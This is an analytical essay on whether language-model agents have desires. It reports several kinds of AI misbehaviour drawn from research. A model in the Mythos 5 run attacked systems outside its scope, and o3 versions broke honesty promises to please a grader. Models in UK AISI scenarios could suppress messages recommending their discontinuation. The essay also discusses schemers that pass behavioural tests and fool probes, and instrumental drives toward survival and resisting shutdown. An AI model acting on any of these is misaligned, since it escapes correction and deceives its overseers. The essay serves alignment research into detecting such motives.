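Language models first learn to predict the next word, but later training gives them new functions. When a developer rewards a model for repairing software, it rewards whole sequences of actions according to whether they achieve the result. This training selects outputs for serving a goal, as Butlin's condition requires, so agents trained this way probably meet the condition, at least for the kinds of task they trained on. Saying that language models only ever predict the next word therefore doesn't settle whether they have desires. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls this argument the "redescription fallacy". It confuses what shaped a system with a full description of what the system does.

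His other condition is about how an agent comes to have its desires. In people, several processes tend to make desires fit together. If you want to become a concert pianist and also want to be home by five every day, the frustration will push you to give up one or the other. The same reward signals shape all your desires, your activities create new ones and let old ones fade, and you can endorse or reject a desire on reflection. No such processes shaped Isabella's goals. Her designers wrote them. The system periodically prompts the model to draw general insights from her recent memories, but this doesn't revise her goals.

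The goal in an ordinary user's prompt also fails the second condition, because the user supplies it fully formed. A more general disposition to do what an assignment requires might meet the condition, since it develops over long training in which the same rewards also shape the model's other dispositions. In Anthropic's replays, the research model readily gave up on the flag once it had permission to quit. Such a model could meet Butlin's condition for wanting to carry out assignments but not for wanting the flag. It is less clear how well the model's dispositions cohere, since Anthropic also found its models reckless.

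It's also unclear whether a desire has to have this kind of history or whether human desires just usually do. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call the general version of this difficulty the specificity problem. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If a theory makes that discomfort part of what a belief is, then by that theory a system without it has no beliefs, but the discomfort may just be a fact about humans. Similarly, if a hypnotist made you crave olives overnight, most people would say you wanted olives the next morning, even though your other desires hadn't had time to adjust.

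Butlin's conditions are easier to defend if the question is about wellbeing, which is what he and his opponents were discussing. Many philosophers who think a life goes well when desires are satisfied don't want to count satisfying a compulsion. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains that they therefore distinguish "genuine" desires from the rest, and that an AI system might have desires without having any genuine ones. This distinction matters less for predicting conduct, because an isolated compulsion to find the flag could cause as much damage as a well-integrated desire for it.

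### Are the agents' dispositions stable enough?

Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have internal representations, partly because of an experiment with the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. By applying probes to the model's activity, they could then determine whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a system can represent a board without wanting to win, so Goldstein and Levinstein also look for stable dispositions to act.

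Economic games provide suggestive evidence that language model agents have desires. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers as proposer if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, write and test code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. An interpretationist would naturally explain this behavior with beliefs about the code and a desire to give the user what they asked for.

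Goldstein and Levinstein still think the matter is open, and give several reasons for doubt.

The objection that an agent's apparent desires derive entirely from its instructions has never been very strong, even though most agents in late 2026 still get their main goal from the user. A plumber can want to stop a leak even though a customer chose the job. A prompt also can't by itself explain why the agent follows it, or why the agent looks for another way when its first plan fails.

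**Sessions are short-lived.** Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that start each session from a blank slate, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up. This reason has weakened the most, because runs can last well over a thousand actions and some agents keep notes from one session to the next. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against treating language model agents like normal agents, holds that memory and tools don't fix the underlying problem, because the model itself is stateless. The model does keep nothing between calls except what the surrounding program feeds back to it, but a person with severe amnesia who relies on a notebook can still have desires.

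**The dispositions are shallow.** Raphaël Millière has argued that current alignment training produces tendencies that depend on the prompt, not real deliberation about what one ought to do. On this view, an agent's apparent goals are a patchwork drawn from its pretraining, its later training, and instructions from the developer and the user. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 run, the reminder about which systems were in scope lost much of its effect within three of the model's own turns. A firm commitment to staying in scope shouldn't fade that quickly, which suggests that this view is still partly right.

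**Small changes in wording change the behaviour.** Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that these agents have desires. It's hard to say that a system pursues one end by various means if rephrasing the request changes the end. But some changes in wording carry information, and an agent with stable desires should respond to those. If Mythos 5 stopped because the reminder told it something about the limits of the task, a Humean would say that its beliefs changed but its desires didn't. The reminder's position also mattered, which is more troubling because the limits were the same three turns later.

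Even this doesn't rule out a stable desire. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a system can have an ability and still fail to show it. Language models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive text in chunks, without direct access to the letters. Similarly, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's ark. Mythos 5 might likewise have lost track of the reminder as new text accumulated, while still being disposed to respect the limits whenever it was keeping track of them. Researchers could check this by asking the model what the limits are just before it goes out of scope. If it listed them correctly and then attacked an outside system anyway, poor memory wouldn't explain its behaviour.

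Some dispositions do seem fairly steady. Anthropic's 2025 welfare assessment of its Claude 4 models, which Daily Nous (2025) quotes, reported "consistent behavioral preferences".

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to reconcile instability with having a mind. The first is that each session produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. If you ask a model for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to beat you at chess and has no interest in poetry. This explains differences between sessions well, but the fading reminder is a change within a single run. We could say that a new agent took over partway through, but adding agents until each one is consistent repeats what we did with the twitching robot, whose utility function was just a list of its movements.

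They also suggest that the instability is only apparent. A single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce very different outputs on different occasions, and some contradictions might arise because the model says things it doesn't believe. This hypothesis is better because it could be proved wrong. It implies that a change shouldn't affect the agent's behaviour if it doesn't affect what would please the user. Moving the reminder seems to be such a change, yet it did affect the behaviour, so a desire to please can't be the whole explanation. It could still be the strongest of several dispositions, just as the tendency to go to the corner was the mouse's strongest in many mazes.

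### Characters that want things

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and his colleagues describe a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, if the character says it wants something, the desire belongs to the character rather than the model, just as Macbeth's ambition is not the actor's.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. You ask a chatbot to think of an object, and it answers your questions with yes or no until you give up and it names the object. If you then have the model generate its last answer again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers, because it never settled on one object as a person would. They say the same is true of character. At any point, the text so far is compatible with many characters, perhaps one who wants to help you and another who wants to trick you, and each new line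 narrows the range.

This describes Smallville well. It is a worse description of an agent that has had a lot of further training, because that training makes one kind of character much more likely than the others and then rewards what this character achieves. The comparison with an actor also fails in an important way. An actor who plays a burglar has other desires, such as getting home after the show, which explain why he stops burgling when the play ends. If the model has no such desires behind its character, nothing would make it step out of the role. Shanahan and his colleagues themselves warn that a system playing a character with an instinct for survival could do real harm if it could act in the world.

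The role-play view may even support the case for desires. If the model has no desires of its own, there is no puppeteer whose beliefs and desires explain the character's behavior. The character therefore passes the Reality Requirement, and on a dispositional account, something has the character's desires for as long as the role lasts.

A paper listed on Butlin's PhilPeople page is about what would have the desires, if there are any. It presents three answers as the strongest: the mind might belong to the model as it runs in one conversation, to a persona within one conversation, or to a persona of the model more generally. The paper draws on research into persona vectors, which are patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to character traits. The answer matters for testing. If the desires belong to a persona that appears in many conversations, observing it in one tells us something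 about the others. If each conversation has its own mind, we would need a separate reason to think that these minds want similar things.

Others doubt that either the model or its characters want anything. The talk *Desire homuncularism* builds on Dennett's late idea that real minds consist of parts with their own simple forms of caring and agency. On this view, complex desires about the world must be made of simpler ones. Your desire for a glass of water, for example, might depend on how your cells balance their salt levels. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, seems to lack such parts, and language models may lack them too. This view departs from Dennett's earlier view of the chess computer, and it captures the common intuition that nothing is at stake for such programs. But AlphaGo played to win without any parts that cared, so their absence doesn't show that a system will pursue its goals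 half-heartedly.

### Quasi-desires

David Chalmers proposes a way to set this dispute aside in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He says a system has a quasi-desire for something if it can be appropriately interpreted, based on its behaviour, as desiring that thing. Interpretationists define desire itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new word, and takes no position on whether quasi-desires are real desires. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, then other things being equal it will give that solution.

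A quasi-desire, unlike a desire-like state, doesn't have to be inside the system, so even the chess computer with the enormous table of moves could have a quasi-desire to win. *Resources for Chapter 3*, from If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book about the dangers of advanced AI, uses "wants" in a similar way. In the book's sense, an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, by reliably steering towards certain outcomes and adapting to obstacles. Someone who uses the word this way can discuss the dangers without first showing that the AI has feelings.

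The instability of language models could be a problem here too, because we may not be able to interpret an erratic system as having even quasi-desires. Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour, which he thinks current models have, and that they may lack quasi-desires in areas where they are inconsistent. This seems right, but it limits what we can infer. If we ascribe a quasi-desire to stay in scope to a model because of how it behaves in short tasks, it may not have that quasi-desire in a run of a thousand steps.

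The term "quasi-desire" also doesn't help decide between Humeans and anti-Humeans. An agent might keep its promises solely because it judges that it ought to, with no prior desire to do so. We could still interpret its behaviour as showing a desire to keep promises, so it would have that quasi-desire. Nearly any agent that acts purposefully will have quasi-desires, so a Humean theory that is only about quasi-desires is almost trivially true. We would have to know more about what happens inside an AI agent to find out whether a judgement could move it to act without a desire.

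### Why internal measurements need behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein note that we have far less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but that we have "perfect internal access" to the models. They expect that as researchers learn what the models' representations do, it will become clearer, at least to representationalists, whether models have beliefs and desires.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are less optimistic. They describe a common method in which researchers find a candidate state inside a model, compare it with a list of features that beliefs, desires or intentions should have, and label it as whichever it matches. One problem is that the result depends on the researchers' initial concepts. In the Othello model, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified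 the game's features by colour or by whose turn it was.

They are more worried that probes can't tell similar mental states apart. A defence lawyer may assume the client is innocent for the purposes of a trial, and plan everything around that, without believing it. Michael Bratman calls this state acceptance. A probe trained to detect which statements a model treats as true would probably respond to both acceptance and belief, since both guide what the model does next. With a person, we distinguish them by changing the situation. The lawyer's acceptance ends outside the courtroom, or when the practical stakes change, whereas a belief tends to stay the same across situations and change with the evidence.

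Intentions raise similar questions. Friedman and Duede discuss work by the philosopher Williams, who considers two kinds of internal state that might count as intentions. When a prompt contains a few examples of a task, some models form a representation of the task that makes them carry it out. And when a model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can trace internal features that affect its choice of the final word. Williams argues that such states have some but not all of the properties of intentions. For example, they have abstract content that several different actions could satisfy. In Bratman's account, intentions also resist reconsideration and have to fit with the agent's other plans.

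Friedman and Duede consider a list of typical signs of desire that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use, which includes action, pleasure and attention. On this account, a system has a desire if it shows enough of these signs. Researchers could look for some of them inside a model, but Friedman and Duede suspect that it will also be important to give the system various options, including some that affect its own survival, and see what it does in many different settings. They conclude that perfect internal access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying desires. They still want researchers to combine internal evidence with behavioural tests, because several combinations of belief and desire can fit the same behaviour (the umbrella problem).

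Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity in Mythos 5 that was strong whenever the model pursued the flag. The pattern might represent the flag as something to get, but it might also represent what the user wants, or what usually happens next in stories about hacking contests. The researchers could replay the run and have the user say halfway through that the flag no longer matters. If the pattern faded and the model stopped looking for the flag, that would suggest the pattern had been tracking the user's wishes. If the model kept looking after the pattern faded, something other than the pattern must have been driving the search.

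## Can we tell from behaviour what motivates a model?

A model that wants the flag for its own sake and a model that wants to satisfy the user will both look for the flag until the user stops caring about it. Until then, an observer can't tell them apart by their behaviour. Training rewards a model for what it does, so if two motives lead to the same behaviour, training strengthens both.

### How training favours some motives over others

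Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, turn this into a general account. They treat a trained model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that affect what it does. A pattern has a lot of influence if the model would often act differently without it. Reinforcement learning increases a pattern's influence when the pattern leads to actions that earn reward.

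Mallen and Shlegeris define a motivation as a pattern that favours whatever actions the model believes will lead to some outcome, which can be as small as a closing bracket after an opening one. The definition is only about behaviour, so nothing inside the model has to look like a belief or a desire. They admit that someone who invents enough small motivations can describe any behaviour this way, much as a long enough utility function fits the twitching robot. The account becomes informative when it predicts which motivations will survive training.

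Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second model that rates the code. To predict how well a motivation will do, you first work out how an agent with that motivation would act in training. You then estimate how much those actions would help the motivation keep its influence once training is over and people are using the agent. In the simplest version, the actions help only by earning reward.

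An agent that wants to write correct code will score well in training but not as well as possible, because some tests are faulty and only incorrect code passes them. Another agent might want a high number in the log file where the developer records its rewards. If it can edit the file, doing so doesn't affect training, so the motivation isn't strengthened. If it can't, the best way to get a high number there is to earn a high reward, so training strengthens the motivation. Training can therefore strongly favour a motivation that has nothing to do with good code, as long as the agent has to write high-scoring code to satisfy it.

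Mallen and Shlegeris find that three kinds of motivation can earn the highest possible reward. An agent might want the reward itself, or something closely connected to it, such as keeping its influence over what the model does. It might instead be what they call a schemer, an agent that has a long-term goal, like filling the world with paperclips, and behaves well in training so that it survives to pursue that goal later. Or it might have a "kludge", a mixture of narrow motivations and habits that each apply in certain contexts and together happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour. The motivation the developer intended can earn the highest possible reward only if the reward is free of mistakes.

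When several motivations would all earn the maximum reward, which one a network learns depends on other factors. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss several, and they point in different directions. One general motive may take fewer parameters to store than a kludge of hundreds of habits, which makes the kludge less likely. But habits are quick, while a schemer that wants paperclips has to keep working out how today's reward will help it make them. There are also far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which might make schemers more likely. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* replied that such counting arguments fail unless they rest on facts about what neural networks tend to learn. This seems right, since calculators usually give the correct answer to a sum even though there are far more incorrect ones.

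Training also rarely produces a model that earns the maximum possible reward. Many current models probably finish training without trying certain ways of cheating, so those cheats are never rewarded and the models stay closer to what they learned in pretraining. If the developer catches and penalises a cheat a few times early in training, the model may never try a subtler version that would have worked.

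Mallen has since stressed that the account has a bigger omission, the effect of a model's own reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. Suppose an agent has learned both to reassure users and to be frank with them, and notices that it can't always do both. It might think about this and settle on frankness, and its reward history might not explain why. Mallen compares this with human culture, which explains many human desires that natural selection among our ancestors doesn't.

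### A grader that errs on ten tasks

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 tasks, and an automatic grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. On 990 tasks, the grader rewards the answer that helps the user. On the other 10, it mistakenly rewards an unhelpful answer, such as a program that passes a faulty test by giving the wrong result. A model that aims to help the user earns a total reward of 990, while a model that aims for whatever the grader rewards, and can tell where the grader goes wrong, earns 1,000.

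The two models give the same answers to 990 tasks, so those answers are no evidence about which model we have, however carefully someone reads them. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(answers if it aims to help) / P(answers if it aims to please).

Both probabilities are the same for each of the 990 tasks, so the fraction is 1, and even odds stay even after 990 good answers. Only the other ten tasks can change the odds. A researcher who reads 50 answers at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of those ten, and would have to read about 260 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The researcher would also have to notice that the grader was wrong. Someone who checks the answers with the same grader will see scores of 99% and 100% and conclude that the second model is slightly better.

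We couldn't identify the motive even from all ten answers. A schemer would also earn 1,000, and so would a model with the right mixture of habits. Mallen and Shlegeris add another possibility, which again raises the problem of separating beliefs from desires. When a helpful model loses reward for refusing to write the wrong result into its program, training might change its beliefs but not its aim, so that it comes to think the developers want it to write that result. It would then earn 1,000 while still trying to help.

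They suggest that developers run "honest tests" by credibly offering the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. The table shows roughly what we should expect.

| The model's motive | Reward in training | Response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| To help | 990 | Probably refuses |
| To help, with a false belief about what the developers want | 1,000 | Depends on whether it takes the offer as a sign of what they want |
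| To please the grader | 1,000 | Accepts |
| A long-term goal | 1,000 | Refuses, so that the developers will release it |
| A mixture of habits | 1,000 | Depends on which habits the offer triggers |

The test is good at exposing a model that is motivated by reward, but it doesn't separate a helpful model from a competent schemer, which is the distinction that matters most for safety.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI describe an experiment along these lines. A model may suspect a test if its prompt says what the grader rewards, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents that described two authorities with different preferences. They then measured how much its behaviour depended on what it believed about the grader. This is close to the test for a desire that Stalnaker's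 definition suggests.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On several tasks, later versions sided with the grader more often. Late versions broke promises to be honest when they believed the grader cared more about finishing the task. Models that the researchers deliberately trained to exploit flaws in their rewards became substantially more sensitive to beliefs about the grader.

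The model's conduct changed when only its beliefs about the grader did, which is better evidence of a motive than any number of high scores. This result also fits the route to reward-seeking that Turner came to accept for language models. A model might instead defer to the grader because it thinks the grader knows what the developers want, but that explanation is less plausible for a model that breaks a promise to be honest.

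### What models report about their motivation

An easier method is to ask the model. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 small tasks. All five were older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, while repetitive tasks, such as counting from one to a billion, got low ratings. The answers were similar when the researchers asked again in a new session, with an average correlation of 0.88.

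The models then did the tasks, and another language model graded the results. Ratings from before the task correlated at 0.33 with overall performance, 0.31 with apparent effort and 0.18 with answer length. The ratings therefore account for about 11% of the variation in overall performance. Some of this may have nothing to do with motivation. No model can count to a billion in one answer, so a model that gives that task a low rating and then does it badly may have recognised that it is impossible.

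The ratings also predicted choices. The researchers offered each model 1,500 pairs of tasks and told it to pick one and do it, but stopped it once it had chosen. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher than the other on average. Since it gave those ratings in separate sessions, they must reflect something fairly stable about how it responds to tasks.

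In another part of the study, the researchers began the prompt with a sentence promising the model $1,000, threatening it with punishment or telling it that its effort would make no difference. Models strongly avoided a task with the discouraging message and put less effort into it if they had to do it. The encouraging messages raised the ratings, but their effects on effort and performance varied from model to model. This part of the design deals with the worry about difficulty, because the researchers could attach the same message to any task. But the discouraging message also said there was "no point in trying hard", and a model that follows instructions might try less for that reason alone.

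The reports may also largely reflect what people have written about their own motivation. Human participants expected people to be keen on volunteering at an animal shelter and AI systems not to be, but the models reported high motivation for it, even though a language model can't do the physical work. Across 60 tasks, the models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what participants expected of people and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI. Nahum and colleagues conclude only that models behave as if they have motivation. Their results support a modest version of that claim, in which a model's report partly predicts what it will choose and only weakly predicts how hard it will work.

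### Coherent preferences and the format of the question

If a model has values that guide what it does, its preferences should fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". To allow for inconsistent answers, they represented each outcome's utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

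P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If a parrot has a mean of 1 and a kayak a mean of 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.125, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

This description fitted larger models better. Their preferences were rarely circular. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences over a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them over fewer than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity.

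Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They have shown that the answers aren't random, but a program that ranked outcomes by how cheerful their descriptions sound would also never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The internal evidence is more interesting because it suggests that the model represents the ranking internally. To find out whether the ranking guides the model's choices, someone would have to alter it and see whether the choices change.

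Their most striking finding was that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put similar questions to the same model. It again showed unequal preferences when it had to favour one country, but it answered "No preference" for every pair of countries when that option was available.

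They also found that five leading models often changed their answers to opinion surveys when the options came in reverse order, or when they had to give a number instead of words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. The researchers conclude that models largely construct their answers in response to how they are asked.

The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. A prejudiced person might tick a box marked "no preference", and developers train models to treat nationalities alike, so the model may just have learned what to say. But someone forced to choose between two identical tins of soup will also pick one, and may always pick the one on the left, without valuing it more. We can't tell from either format whether GPT-4o is more like the prejudiced person or the person choosing soup. Khan and colleagues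 tested only one model on this question, and their result doesn't cast doubt on the low rate of circular preferences over the 500 outcomes. It does undermine the inference that a model that answers consistently in one format has a value that would guide it elsewhere.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tried to test more than stated preferences by making 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task with a certain number of items and doing it with twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Among tasks with the same length of output, models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models strongly avoided questions whose honest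 answers would be unwelcome.

Wang and colleagues point out that developers have no obvious reason to train an aversion to tedious work, since many customers want AI to do that work. The finding is still consistent with the behavioral selection model, because rewarding a model for sorting forty words doesn't reward it for choosing forty words over twenty. An aversion picked up from human writing could therefore survive later training. Wang and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to the models from before that training.

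Wang and colleagues' results on coherence have a weakness, because several models tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. On tasks from various occupations, more capable models seemed to have more coherent preferences, but when the researchers left out models with a strong position bias, the remaining trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. On the question-answering tasks, most of the trend remained. They reply that a model with such a bias is incoherent anyway. That is true, but a model can stop favouring the first option without acquiring values.

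### Varying the situation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, studied motives by changing a model's circumstances. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model chose which messages a chief executive would see, and could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the AI. The researchers varied 12 features of these situations independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

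They called six of the features strategic, because they affect what an agent with goals would gain or lose by misbehaving. These include whether the prompt gives the model a goal, whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want, and whether the model faces replacement. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the amount of irrelevant text and the date.

To measure the features' effects, Järviniemi and colleagues assumed that each one multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by some amount. For example, if a model misbehaves 10% of the time, the odds are 1 to 9. A feature that multiplies them by 1.5 makes them 1.5 to 9, a rate of about 14%. A goal conflict had roughly this effect, though its size depended on how capable the models were. Goal instructions or goal conflicts sometimes had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular workplace, and in 92% of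 those cases they increased misbehaviour. Overall, the strategic features accounted for about half of what the researchers could explain, and the other features for the rest.

The even split is hard to interpret, because it would have come out differently with another list of features. Individual results are more informative. If a model misbehaves to bring about some result, it should do so less when misbehaving wouldn't work. Järviniemi and colleagues also varied whether misbehaving would work and found only small effects, which they take as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences. They suggest that the models responded more to whatever stood out in the story. But the prompts sometimes described conflicts and threats over several paragraphs and indicated more subtly whether misbehaving would work, so the models may have missed it.

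The largest effects of goal conflict also have an innocent explanation. In one workplace, a user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a decision about buying computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always sent it unless there was a conflict of goals. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models had often asked the user for clarification first, which is sensible when people disagree. The study counted this as misbehaviour because the email didn't go out.

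Misbehaviour was so rare at first that Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust the workplaces to produce more of it. Such adjustments can easily create a false result. Suppose someone keeps rewriting a scenario in which a model faces replacement until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because the rewriting was tuned to quirks of that exact scenario. The researchers guarded against this by trying out their adjustments on random combinations of features and models. They couldn't rule out that some models behaved differently because they recognised a test, and the Claude 4.5 models often wrote that they were being tested.

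UK AISI's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, says that the results partly support, but don't establish, the view that models sometimes act on goals at odds with their users'. It explains that a model might delete more messages during a conflict because it wants to win, or because the conflict draws its attention to the option of deleting them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a situation in which the option to delete messages is just as noticeable to the model but using it would harm the model's side.

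### Looking inside and intervening

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from either behaviour or a system's internal states. An interpretationist might agree that there is no further fact about whether a model really has a goal. But the grader example doesn't depend on such a fact, because someone who thinks the model aims to help and someone who thinks it aims to please the grader make different predictions about ten tasks, and one of them will be wrong.

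Alignment researchers proposed a science of model intentions in 2026 to find evidence of this kind. They build on the persona selection model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the idea that language models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The researchers want to explain why this character acts as it does in a given situation. They distinguish a model's aim in a particular episode from the lasting drives, values and priorities that produce such aims. Besides observing ordinary behaviour, they recommend examining the model's internals, because two systems that behave alike may work differently, and using interventions designed to make rival motives lead to different actions.

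One proposed starting point is "inverse constitution learning". Some developers write a constitution, a document that sets out a model's values and which of them should take priority. Inverse constitution learning tries to work out from a model's behaviour, explanations and internal activity what constitution it is in effect following. Even identifying one level of priorities would be useful. If researchers knew that a model put avoiding harm above being helpful, they could try to predict the point at which it would stop helping with a request, and then test that prediction.

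Inferring a model's motives from its behaviour is difficult for two reasons. A string of meaningless characters can sometimes make a model misbehave, so researchers would need a way to distinguish such accidents from lasting motives. The motives may also be hard to put into words. A list of an author's favourite words and sentence patterns can fail to capture the author's style. Similarly, a model's tendency to flatter might come from a complicated interaction between seeking approval, following instructions and being unsure.

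*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* suggests what internal evidence might look like. The researchers trained several language models in a maze unconnected to their other tasks, and extracted one pattern of activity for rewarded runs and another for punished ones. When they added the punishment pattern during an unrelated task, the model refused more, expressed more uncertainty and kept going back over its steps. The reward pattern had the opposite effects. The researchers interpret the two patterns as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals, and think the models already had this estimate before reinforcement learning.

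Such an estimate could help in the grader example, although it wouldn't reveal what the goals are. Researchers could measure it while the model gives one of the ten unhelpful answers that the grader rewards. The estimate should indicate that things are going well if the model aims to please the grader, and badly if it aims to help and realises that the answer is useless. Nobody knows yet whether the estimate is precise enough for this, and it couldn't distinguish a model that wants to please the grader from one that wrongly believes the answer is helpful.

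Internal evidence matters most for telling a helpful model from a schemer, because a schemer that recognises a behavioural test can pass it. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a model has much less control over how its computations look at a low level than over its behaviour, so internal measurements would be harder to fake. They also warn that such measurements may be unreliable. If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects a bad motive, the training may have removed the motive or only changed the activity that the probe reads.

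## What does the instrumental convergence argument assume about motivation?

Developers who can't identify a model's final goal might still be able to predict some of what it will do. Bostrom describes three ways to predict the behaviour of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have that person's motives. And if we know almost nothing about its goals, we can ask what would be useful for nearly any goal. His instrumental convergence argument takes this last approach, and it has roughly six steps:

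1. The agent has a final goal that extends into the future.
2. For a wide range of final goals and situations, surviving, having more resources and keeping the same final goal would make success more likely.
3. The agent therefore has an instrumental reason to survive, acquire resources and keep its final goal.
4. An intelligent agent will probably recognise this reason.
5. An agent that recognises the reason will probably act on it, unless something outweighs it.
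6. So the agent will probably seek survival, resources and the preservation of its goals.

Bostrom goes from step 2 to step 6 in one sentence, writing that certain things would help with many goals, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued".

The sand-counting machine has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own life. Bostrom thinks keeping the same goal matters even more than survival for software, because software can copy itself. If an identical copy of the counting program is running elsewhere, the count can continue after the original is deleted, but not if every copy's goal is changed to counting shells.

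Resources can be useful even for a modest goal. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then check again. It would have a reason to continue as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

He also lists exceptions. An agent may gain nothing by seeking resources if equally powerful rivals already hold them all. Intelligence isn't always worth the resources it requires either. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain once it has attached itself to a suitable rock.

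### From having a reason to acting on it

The instrumental reason in step 3 is a normative reason, and people often fail to act on such reasons. Someone may want to keep their teeth, know that flossing would help, and still not floss. Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to recognise its instrumental reasons more often "and so act in ways" that serve its goals. But by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and a system can have that skill without acting on its conclusions. For example, a chess program in analysis mode finds the best move for either side without playing it.

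The agent's intelligence therefore explains why it would recognise the reason, but its goal has to explain why it would act on that reason. If having a goal means being disposed to do whatever one believes will achieve it, as on Stalnaker's account of desire, an agent with the goal is already disposed to act on the reason. If the "goal" is only the standard a designer uses to score the agent, the agent may have no such disposition. The argument works only if the goal in step 1 can motivate the agent in step 5.

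The argument doesn't assume that feelings move the agent to pursue its goal. Steve Omohundro, who made an earlier version of the argument in 2008, used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. *Instrumental succession* explains that such a drive is a disposition, not a conscious or psychological mechanism, but that some people still objected to the word because it implies desire. Bostrom avoids it for a similar reason. But in his tax return example, something still gets people to fill out the form, even though they may feel no urge to file.

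An agent may also have several final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even if survival would help with one of them, it might not help with the whole set. Suppose an assistant wants to finish a report and also wants its user to be able to stop it at any time. Resisting shutdown would serve the first goal and defeat the second.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid any claim about what most goals have in common. If a goal requires the agent to keep running for some time, shutting the agent down early sets that goal back. This is true by definition, but it doesn't establish how many goals require this. For example, if an assistant wants a report finished and doesn't mind who finishes it, shutting the assistant down need not set that goal back, because a colleague could take over.

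### What does it take to promote a goal?

If you want to stay dry but your umbrella is full of holes, you have no reason to open it, because that wouldn't promote your goal. Almost all philosophers accept the principle behind this example, that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin uses this principle to restate Bostrom's argument. He adds the premise that acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources would promote almost any goals a superintelligent agent might have. It follows that almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to do so, which could be dangerous for humans.

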